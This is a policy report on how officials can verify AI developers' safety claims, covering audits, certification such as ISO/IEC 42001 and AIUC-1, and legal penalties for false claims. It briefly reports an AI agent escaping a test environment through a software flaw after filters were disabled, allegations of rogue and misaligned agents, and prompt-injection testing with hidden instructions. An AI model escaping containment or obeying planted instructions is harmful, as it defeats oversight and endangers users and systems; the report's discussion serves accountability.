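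Auditors also have questions that can't be answered with a score, such as whether the minutes of a meeting record an objection. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor in an attested environment to read private material and answer questions about it. The experiments used an existing Gemini model and only simulated the secure hardware, so the results are better evidence of how well the AI reads than of how well the system keeps secrets. Outsiders would also have to trust the AI not to misread the files, even if the company had written them to mislead it.

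### Statistical signatures and mathematical proofs

An auditor without secure hardware can still compare how two models behave. Suppose the auditor asks the audited model and the public product the same question 1,000 times each. The audited model gives a particular answer 300 times, and the product gives it 360 times. If the two were the same model with the same settings, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

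*IMMACULATE* (2026) finds that such methods need few resources and are easy to use but offer no firm guarantees, because a provider might be able to substitute a heavily compressed model undetected. Brundage and colleagues add that little research has examined whether these methods would reveal a change to a filter or to a model's hidden instructions. A match is therefore modest evidence that the models are the same. If the results don't match, there is good reason to ask the developer what changed, though the explanation may be innocent.

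Zero-knowledge proofs are much more rigorous. A developer could use one to prove mathematically that its secret model got a certain score, without revealing anything else or requiring anyone to trust a chip. But according to *IMMACULATE*, these proofs take a lot of computation to produce and usually work only for models that calculate in whole numbers, which suits modern AI hardware badly. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, so zero-knowledge proofs are not yet practical for checking a frontier model.

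### Logs and accounts of computing power

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If an auditor keeps a copy of the latest hash each week, the auditor can detect a backdated approval that the company inserts later. But the log won't reveal that an entry was false when someone made it, or that a release went unrecorded. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an employee who carries a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

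Computing power is harder to hide, but records of its use must be nearly complete to rule out a secret training run. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, could do about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year. Training a model at the state laws' threshold of 10^26 would take about 3% of that, so the company could account for 95% of its computing and still have trained a secret frontier model with the rest.

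*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a company's group of AI computers. This would give inspectors raw evidence of what the company used them for. To find computers that the company hadn't declared, inspectors would need other evidence, such as chip sales records or electricity bills.

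Proof of training goes further by linking a model to the computing that produced it. The developer saves versions of the model during training. A checker picks some of them at random, repeats the training between one saved version and the next, and sees whether the results match closely enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a variant in which inspectors analyse logs from a sample of chips. It also describes a proposed security processor that would share a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, count the chip's operations and erase its own secret keys if anyone broke in. Brundage and colleagues still listed proof of training as a research priority in January 2026, so policymakers should not expect developers to supply it soon.

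### What these tools can verify

The technical methods work best on precise factual claims. They can show which model an auditor tested, which questions the auditor used, what the model scored and whether the developer changed the pass mark. They may eventually show how much computing power a company used, provided inspectors know about all its chips.

Methods for verifying claims without exposing secrets can't show that a company made sound judgements. A developer could commit to a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, run it on secure hardware and record everything in a perfect log, without ever considering whether the model could hack a power grid. Someone with relevant expertise has to read the developer's list of threats and ask what is missing.

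When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it examined 15 of Anthropic's claims. It rated the information as adequate for 14 and gave no rating for the other, but it found significant problems with the reasoning or analysis behind seven. For example, Anthropic's main evidence that the model's ability to work on its own was limited came from a small survey of its employees. Secure hardware could prove that nobody had altered their answers, but it would not address METR's objection that the employees might not notice a dangerous new ability.

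## Certification for developers of any size

Most AI companies are too small for the frontier laws or have never trained a frontier model. A typical one has a few dozen staff and builds its product on a model it rents from a larger developer. It might sell a coding agent that writes and runs software, or a companion app that people talk to as they would to a friend. Government institutes are unlikely to test its product. Even the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, at $300,000, could cost more than the company spends on safety in a year.

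Some narrower laws cover small firms. California, for example, makes operators of companion chatbots publish their protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. On most other questions, a small firm has to find its own way to convince officials, and certification is the most established option.

### How certification works

Certification starts with a standard. A management-system standard lists what an organisation must do to control part of its work, such as assigning responsibility, recording problems and fixing their causes. ISO 9001 covers quality, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security.

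The company then hires a certification body, a private firm that audits against the standard. Its auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. Later they interview staff and examine records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. If they find a serious gap, the company must fix it before getting a certificate.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors come back at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the system, and they repeat the full audit before the certificate expires. If the company stops meeting the standard, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

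The company chooses and pays its certifier, so the main protection against leniency is accreditation. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, inspects the certifier's files and watches its auditors at work. Certifiers can sell certificates without accreditation, so an official should check the certificate for the accreditation body's mark.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006

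ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies this method to AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems and intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. According to the Estonian standards body EVS, the standard covers leadership, planning, staff competence, risk assessment, monitoring, internal audits and corrective action. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where training data came from. A company can leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

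Under the standard, companies choose their own objectives and decide which risks to accept. It does not limit what a model may do or set a minimum score, so a certificate has the same weakness as a frontier developer's safety framework.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, adding AI-specific rules to the general ones for certifying management systems (ISO, 2025). It covers conflicts of interest, access to the client's documents and the technical knowledge auditors must demonstrate. According to ISO's contents list, 14 of the standard's 31 pages concern how long an audit should take. Rules on audit time make it harder for certifiers to win clients by promising very short audits, but they also limit how cheap an audit can be.

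India's accreditation body, NABCB, has already built the new standard into its procedures. Certifiers use its checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), to list their documents against each requirement, and NABCB's assessors then review the documents.

Few certifiers have been accredited so far. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an American firm that received its own accreditation in May 2025. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* that the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers by September 2026.

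Companies have also been slow to seek certificates. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* lists certification announcements by Amazon's cloud business in November 2024, Anthropic in January 2025 and then Snowflake, Salesforce and ServiceNow. In January 2026 the consultancy BCG said it was among the first 100 organisations certified worldwide. These are all large companies, and the earliest certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006.

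### What a certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that auditors sampled a company's records on certain dates and found that, within a stated scope, the company had the required processes and followed them, but it does not show that any product is safe.

A certificate's scope may be narrow. Amazon's first certificate covered four of its cloud services, so it offered no evidence about the others. An official should ask for the scope statement as well as the certificate and check that the statement names the product in question.

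Even a product within the certificate's scope may be dangerous. Suppose the maker of a coding agent assesses the risk that the agent will delete a customer's files, decides the risk is acceptable and records who made the decision. The auditors can confirm that the company followed its process, but they would not normally test how often the agent deletes files.

The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters began after the company had announced its certification. The auditors may have done nothing wrong, because they had certified how Anthropic managed AI rather than the coverage of a particular filter.

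### Three alternatives

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | OECD reporting framework | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Requirements for a management system, with 38 controls | Guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk | Questionnaire on seven topics, including risk evaluation, security and incidents | More than 50 controls in six areas, plus tests of a particular agent |
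| Who checks | A certification body, ideally accredited | Nobody | Nobody | AIUC runs the tests and an auditor it has accredited reviews the evidence |
| What the public can see | Certificate and scope | Only what the company chooses to publish | The company's answers | Certificate, and sometimes a mark in a public registry |
| Known uptake | About 100 organisations by January 2026, going by BCG's statement | Unknown, because there is no register | 20 organisations by September 2025 | Includes ElevenLabs and BlackLine |

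The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI a year later. Both are free, so a small firm can use them as a checklist to catch anything it has missed. Any company can say that it follows the framework, so the claim is very weak evidence unless the firm shows how it does so. A firm may still have a legal reason to follow the framework, because Texas's AI law offers a defence to some companies that follow NIST's guidance and discover a violation through their own internal review.

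In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report publicly on how they apply it, through a framework run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The first 20 participants ranged from Microsoft and Google to much smaller firms. The OECD doesn't verify the answers, but every company answers the same questions in public, so officials can compare the answers and journalists can look for false ones. A small firm needs only staff time to take part.

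AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that tests a product. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent must undergo new technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

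Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in a company's controls and helps close them. It then attacks the company's AI agent, for example with instructions hidden in a document, and checks whether the agent leaks data or takes actions it shouldn't. Finally, an auditor such as Schellman reviews the evidence.

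AIUC has a serious conflict of interest. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also tests controls that it has just helped the client to improve. To prevent such conflicts, the general ISO rules bar certification bodies from advising clients on the systems they certify. AIUC's founders reply that it would lose money if the agents it insured caused damage. This is a real incentive, but only for harms that the policies cover.

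Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company being assessed decides what to submit. Some controls in the safety and society areas require only documents. The society area covers misuse for cyberattacks and threats to national security, so AIUC-1 may provide its weakest evidence on the risks governments worry about most.

Companies and professional bodies are nevertheless taking up the AIUC-1 certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first to buy insurance backed by it, and Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification process involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. BlackLine, a finance software company, obtained a certificate in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Since July, certified companies have been able to show AIUC's mark in a public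 registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*).

The AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in October to offer an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA's involvement could give the certification more outside authority, but AIUC would still profit from both the certificates and the insurance.

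### Whether certification improves results in other fields

ISO/IEC 42001 is probably too new for anyone to have measured its effects, but researchers have studied older management-system standards. Potoski and Prakash, in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), examined more than 3,000 American industrial facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, cut their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for each facility's past emissions and compliance. King and Lenox found the opposite for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which at first had no outside inspections. The difference suggests that outside audits help, although the studies covered different firms and years.

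Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. This is weak evidence about safety because ISO 9001 is about quality, and well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification.

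A scandal over breast implants shows how badly process audits can fail. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer, and visited it eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never examined the company's business records or inspected its implants. In 2010 French officials discovered that the company had been using cheap industrial silicone.

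Certification seems to produce modest improvements on average and to offer little protection against a company that sets out to deceive. Officials have no equivalent of the pollution studies' emissions figures for most harms from AI products, so they would struggle to tell whether certified AI firms were doing any better.

### An evidence file for a 30-person firm

A small firm can assemble useful evidence with or without a certificate. Imagine a company of 30 people whose companion app, for adults only, runs on a larger developer's model. Its file might contain eight items:

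| Question a policymaker would ask | Item in the file |
|---|---|
| What is the product, and whose model is it? | One page naming the model version, the intended users and what the firm has changed |
| What could go wrong? | A list of the main harms, including those the firm decided not to act on and why |
| Does the app respond safely to someone in crisis? | Results of 600 test conversations written by an outside clinician, with every failure attached |
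| How do you keep children out? | A description of the age check and the results of attempts to get past it |
| What happens when your supplier updates the model? | A dated log showing that the firm repeated its tests after each update |
| Who can switch the app off? | The names of two people with that power and the record of a practice shutdown |
| What has already gone wrong? | An incident log with complaints, causes and fixes |
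| Has anyone outside the firm checked this? | The clinician's signed statement of what they saw and who paid them, plus any certificate and its scope |

The model supplier's system card can't replace these tests. The firm may have instructed the model to act as a devoted friend, which could make it slower to interrupt a conversation and suggest professional help.

Suppose the app responds badly in six of the 600 test conversations, or 1%. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 2.2%. If 2,000 users express suicidal thoughts each month, the app would fail about 20 of them and perhaps more than 40. An official can discuss whether that is acceptable, but couldn't if the firm had written only that it "takes user safety seriously". The estimate assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, so the clinician who wrote them should explain how.

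The incident log may be the hardest item for a careless firm to produce, because someone has to keep it up for months. An official can also compare it with users' public complaints. An empty log from an app with many users would be a bad sign.

Most of this would take a few weeks of staff time, and the clinician would probably be the largest outside cost. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would add some independent confirmation that the firm keeps its logs and follows its procedures. The maker of a coding agent could use the same questions but would test for different failures, such as deleting files, leaking passwords and obeying malicious instructions on a web page. AIUC-1 covers several of these.

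### The United Kingdom's attempt to build a market

Small firms can buy outside checks only if competent people sell them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is meant to bring that about. The government counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but only a fairly small share were independent third parties.

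It identified four obstacles. Customers can't tell good assurance from bad, and one report suggested that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may rely on measurements that could cause harm. Firms struggle to hire people who know both AI and auditing. Clients often withhold the information assessors need. There is also little joint research on new methods.

The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. It warned that certifying a process now might imply agreement on best practice where none exists. The roadmap does not cover certification of AI products, so even if the plan succeeds, an official will learn that a qualified person examined a product but will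 still have to read that person's findings.

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to carry out the plan, led for an initial year by BCS, the professional body for computing. Members include UKAS, the standards body BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. BCS says they are to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that assessors need by the end of the first year. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the industry group techUK expects auditors to be the first to get a professional certificate.

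The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July but mentioned no awards. Accreditation has moved faster. UKAS was still piloting it for ISO/IEC 42001 when the roadmap came out, but BSI now advertises UKAS accreditation in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

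These are reasonable foundations, but so far they are mostly plans for further work. The government's forecast that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 also deserves caution, because a techUK director at the consortium's launch spoke of sixfold growth, which would mean about £6 billion.

Britain's AI Security Institute could help smaller firms more directly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that the institute should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers. One way would be to publish tests that a 30-person firm could run itself.

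### Paperwork and cost

Critics complain that management-system certificates reward good paperwork. Auditors mostly examine records, so a firm with a mediocre product may do better than one with a safe product if its files are tidier. Defenders usually reply that records make it possible to check a company's conduct, and that a firm will act faster in an emergency if it has written down who can shut its product down. Both points are true, but they support keeping records more than relying on the certificate. Officials can reduce the problem by also asking for test results.

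Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. If certification cost $50,000 in fees and staff time, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 million a year and 0.01% for one that earns $500 million. According to a survey the UK government cites, security certification under the Common Criteria took six months to a year on average and was too expensive for many firms.

Supporters can answer that a certificate may save a small firm money if it replaces dozens of customer questionnaires. Governments can also create cheaper levels of certification. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic protections against hacking, and the smallest firms can get the entry-level certificate for a few hundred pounds. The government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims, though careful organisations are probably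 more likely to join. Cyber Essentials works partly because experts agree on the basic protections against hacking, and they agree less on the basic protections for AI. The UK government has planned an AI Essentials Toolkit for start-ups and small firms, which could be a first step towards a similar scheme.

Certification would hurt small firms most if governments required it for public contracts. A careful firm that couldn't afford a certificate would lose to a larger competitor whose certificate might not cover the product it was selling. A procurement office could avoid this by also accepting an evidence file like the one above, and by asking certified bidders for the same test results.

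## What a false or broken safety claim costs a developer

A certificate or an evidence file is worth little if a company can lie in it at no risk. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $50 million by launching a model a month early, but only if it told officials it had finished safety tests that it had cut short. If outsiders had a 10% chance of finding out, a $3 million fine would add only $300,000 to the expected cost of lying. For honesty to pay better, the developer would have to lose more than $500 million if caught. With a 50% chance of discovery, a loss of just over $100 million would be enough.

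Many executives wouldn't lie even if it paid. But a policymaker can't observe their motives, and can find out roughly what they stand to lose. The main sources of loss differ a great deal in size and in how a falsehood would come to light:

| Source of loss | How a falsehood comes to light | Who acts | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bans on false safety statements | Audits, incidents, employees' reports | State attorney general | $1 million to $3 million per violation |
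| Consumer protection law | Harm to users, subpoenas | State attorneys general | Small fines per violation, but sometimes many thousands of violations |
| EU AI Act | Formal requests for documents | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Insurance | Investigation after a claim | Insurer | The company's cover |
| US government contracts | Employees' lawsuits, federal investigations | Justice Department or an employee | Three times the government's loss, plus penalties |

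### The bans in California, New York and Illinois

The three states ban false safety statements in almost identical words. A frontier developer of any size may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its safety framework. The bans aren't limited to published documents, so they seem to cover interviews and testimony to legislators too. The bans don't cover statements about lesser dangers, such as a chatbot's effect on a teenager's mental health.

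All three states exempt a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The second condition prevents a company from protecting itself by never checking its claims. Suppose an executive says the company's model weights are secure, and thieves then copy them. If specialists had recently tested the servers and missed an obscure flaw, the statement was probably both honest and reasonable. If the executive sincerely believed it but nobody had ever tested the servers, it was honest but probably unreasonable.

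Legislators added California's exception late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The exception covers only false statements, so a company that breaks its own framework can be fined even if it sincerely misread the wording. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's belief in its own interpretation might have been a defense against a charge of misleading the public, but not against a charge of breaking the framework.

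California caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's caps were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these fines, and only from large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but face no fine under these provisions.

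### Whether a $3 million fine matters

OpenAI's finance chief wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. The largest fine for a repeat violation in Illinois would be

$3 million / $20,000 million = 0.015%

of that, or about 80 minutes' revenue. OpenAI's revenue has presumably grown since, which makes the fine smaller still. For a developer that barely met the $500 million threshold, it would be 0.6%, or about two days' revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request. On revenue of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million, or 200 times the Illinois maximum.

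The state fines could add up, because the acts don't define what counts as one violation. If a company repeated a false claim in 20 system cards and an Illinois court counted each card separately, the maximum fine would be $58 million, still only 0.3% of $20 billion.

A company in such a case would probably fear the fine least. The attorney general could demand emails and test records, and the company's customers, insurers and other regulators would read whatever came out in court. The acts also leave other legal remedies in place. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues note in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that a published framework may also be subject to California's False Advertising Law.

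Small fines can add up under advertising law. A California court ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants, which came to $302 million after an appeal in 2022. A state may find it harder to treat a safety framework as advertising than a patient brochure, but its case would be easier if the company had quoted the framework in sales material.

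Only California's ban on false statements is in force so far, and the state did not appear to have announced a fine under it by early December 2026. The closest case is California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of deceptive safety claims as well as dangerous development. A public nuisance is conduct that harms the general public, and courts can order those responsible to stop it or pay to remedy it. The California Department of Justice argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

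Other developers may face investigations too. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that California's attorney general was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic. Duball cited reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

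### Nine states' consumer protection suits

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that the company concealed serious risks, suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived the public about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The suit makes ten claims, including fraudulent misrepresentation and negligence (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). The state is seeking damages, a court order, the company's profits from the alleged conduct, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

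Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, fed users' delusions and encouraged some to hurt themselves or others, while OpenAI presented it as safe. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states also say that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. This allegation matters most for assurance, because a court would have to compare what OpenAI said about its testing with the testing it did.

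Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have to produce evidence of alignment before it could continue developing them. No American statute yet requires such evidence.

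According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It responded to the states' allegations about rogue agents by saying that it was reviewing its models' misaligned behaviour and had found nothing close to the July breach of Hugging Face. The company also said that outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour, Levy reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

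No court has ruled on these claims. Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The watchdog Common Sense Media has since said that some of that version's protections don't work as intended. The August improvements could reduce future harm, but they wouldn't make an earlier false statement true.

The financial threat is much larger than under the frontier laws. If Florida proved that OpenAI had misled 100,000 people and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over child safety on Facebook and Instagram, which is 6,000 times Illinois's largest fine. Nearly every state was part of that settlement, so nine states should expect far less. But the settlement still gives an AI company's lawyers good reason to check a safety claim before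 publishing it.

Consumer protection law is limited because it mostly works after people have been hurt, when injured users and their families provide the evidence. If a company exaggerated how well it had tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, there might be no victims to complain until a catastrophe happened.

### Whistleblower protection and its gaps

Employees can expose a false claim before anyone is harmed. California's SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It also prohibits contracts that would prevent such a report. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that could have cost them their vested shares if they criticised the company.

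SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A press officer who knew that an announcement misstated a test result might therefore fall outside the act. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the officer for reporting a suspected violation of law to the government, but not for reporting a danger that broke no law. Legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's protection, although contractors do some of the testing.

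The act protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority and certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to journalists or foreign regulators, including the EU's AI Office, which might be best able to act on the information.

Large developers must provide an internal channel where employees can file reports anonymously, and must update the employee each month on what they have done about the report. Directors and officers must see the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them personally. Employees may not stay anonymous in practice, because if six people worked on a test, their manager could probably guess which of them had complained about it.

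The remedies vary more than the rest of the frontier laws do:

- In California, employees can sue over retaliation, recover their legal fees and ask a judge for a quick order protecting them. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.
- Illinois copied most of the protections, but its act lists no fine for retaliation and creates no right to sue. An employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.
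- New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so its employees also depend on general employment law.
- Connecticut adopted protections like California's. Wilson Sonsini gives 1 October 2026 as the start of its ban on retaliation and 1 January 2027 as the deadline for anonymous channels.

Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must also produce an anonymized annual report on what covered employees have disclosed. Officials elsewhere could compare those reports with companies' system cards to see what kinds of problems companies leave out.

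### How to weigh a resignation

Two employees who publicly left AI developers in autumn 2026 gave policymakers insider accounts without filing formal complaints. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken".

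The companies disagree. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, and it can cite its pause before releasing Astra. Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk from misaligned models as low. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but he also judged current models low-risk. Coxon and Hubinger may therefore disagree less about the danger ahead than about whether the company is responding to it responsibly.

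Robinson's testimony is probably more useful to officials than Coxon's, because Robinson helped produce the documents they read. But nobody can verify that a culture is broken, so officials should ask Robinson which published statements seemed misleading, whether anyone softened a result, and who else was present. Coxon's warning is mainly a forecast and a judgement about responsibility, so officials should assess its reasoning, much as they would an outside expert's.

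Resigning can be costly, which suggests that both people were sincere, but they could still be mistaken. A company with hundreds of safety staff will lose some unhappy ones every year even if it is careful. The people who stay depend on it for their salary and often own its shares.

Suppose an official thinks a company is 60% likely to follow its safety process. A resignation like Robinson's should lower that estimate to 33% if such resignations are three times as likely at companies that don't follow their process as at those that do, and to 56% if they are only 1.2 times as likely. Nobody knows the real ratio. Specific allegations, supporting documents and similar accounts from people who had not discussed them with each other would justify a larger drop.

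### When an incident contradicts an assurance

An incident can test a safety claim more severely than any auditor would. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In their letter, the states contrast OpenAI's description of a secure, isolated test environment with what happened. The company had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking, and the agent escaped through a software flaw. The states also complain that OpenAI never confirmed that the environment was isolated.

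That complaint is about whether OpenAI's confidence was reasonable, even if it was sincere. Alabama, a member of the coalition, then sent its own subpoena, which its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Within weeks, one failure had made a line in a technical description a subject of several government investigations.

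The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts only when the developer learns of it, which gives companies a reason not to look for problems. A company with poor monitoring also learns of fewer incidents, so an official who treated fewer reports as a sign of safety would rank the company with the worst monitoring as the safest. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice incidents involving their own models.

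Companies also have a reason to stay silent about failures, because admitting a minor one exposes them to subpoenas and lawsuits they might otherwise escape. American aviation counters this by rewarding disclosure. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and it didn't involve a crime or an accident.

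The state frontier laws offer no such discount. They do tie fines to the severity of the violation, so an attorney general could publish a policy of treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency and concealment as a reason for the maximum fine. Forgiving every disclosed violation would be risky, because a company could then disclose the same fault every year without fixing it.

### What insurers and government buyers can demand

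An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a financial reason to check safety evidence. It can require an audit before selling a policy, charge customers with better controls less, and refuse to pay if the customer lied. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to give up the policy. For a small firm, losing its cover after a major accident could be far worse than a fine.

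Much of the insurance industry has been moving away from AI risk in 2026, and an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask how safe a model is. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

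The exclusions may also push customers towards specialist insurers that do ask. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents alongside its AIUC-1 tests, and other insurers cover losses when a model performs worse than promised. These policies suit a company whose agent might delete a customer's files, but they give much weaker protection against catastrophes. If an insurer covered a developer for up to $300 million and a disaster cost $10 billion, the insurer would pay for only 3% of the harm and have little reason to spend money preventing the rest.

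Governments can require evidence through their own purchasing, without a new law. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as a system card and an acceptable use policy. The aim was to check for political bias, and agencies didn't have to ask for an audit. They could ask about safety in the same way.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that lies to win a federal contract can owe three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If one of them won such a contract by lying about its safety testing, and a court found that the government had lost the full $200 million, the company would owe $600 million plus the penalties.

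The False Claims Act also lets an employee sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In 2022, the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity in federal contracts. Its former cybersecurity director, who brought the case, received $2.61 million. The company did not admit liability, and the settlement was far below the theoretical maximum, as settlements usually are.

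The act encourages companies to report their own violations by letting a court reduce the damages multiple from three to two if they do so within 30 days and cooperate fully. A company is liable only if its false statement matters to the government's decision to pay, so a contract should specify the tests that the supplier claims to have run.

### Whether penalties encourage accuracy or vagueness

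A contributor to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that California's ban rewards companies for avoiding the subject of catastrophic risk, because silence is safer than a statement a court might later call misleading. This objection is serious because policymakers learn a lot from researchers who speak freely in interviews and blog posts, and a cautious legal department would prefer researchers not to do so.

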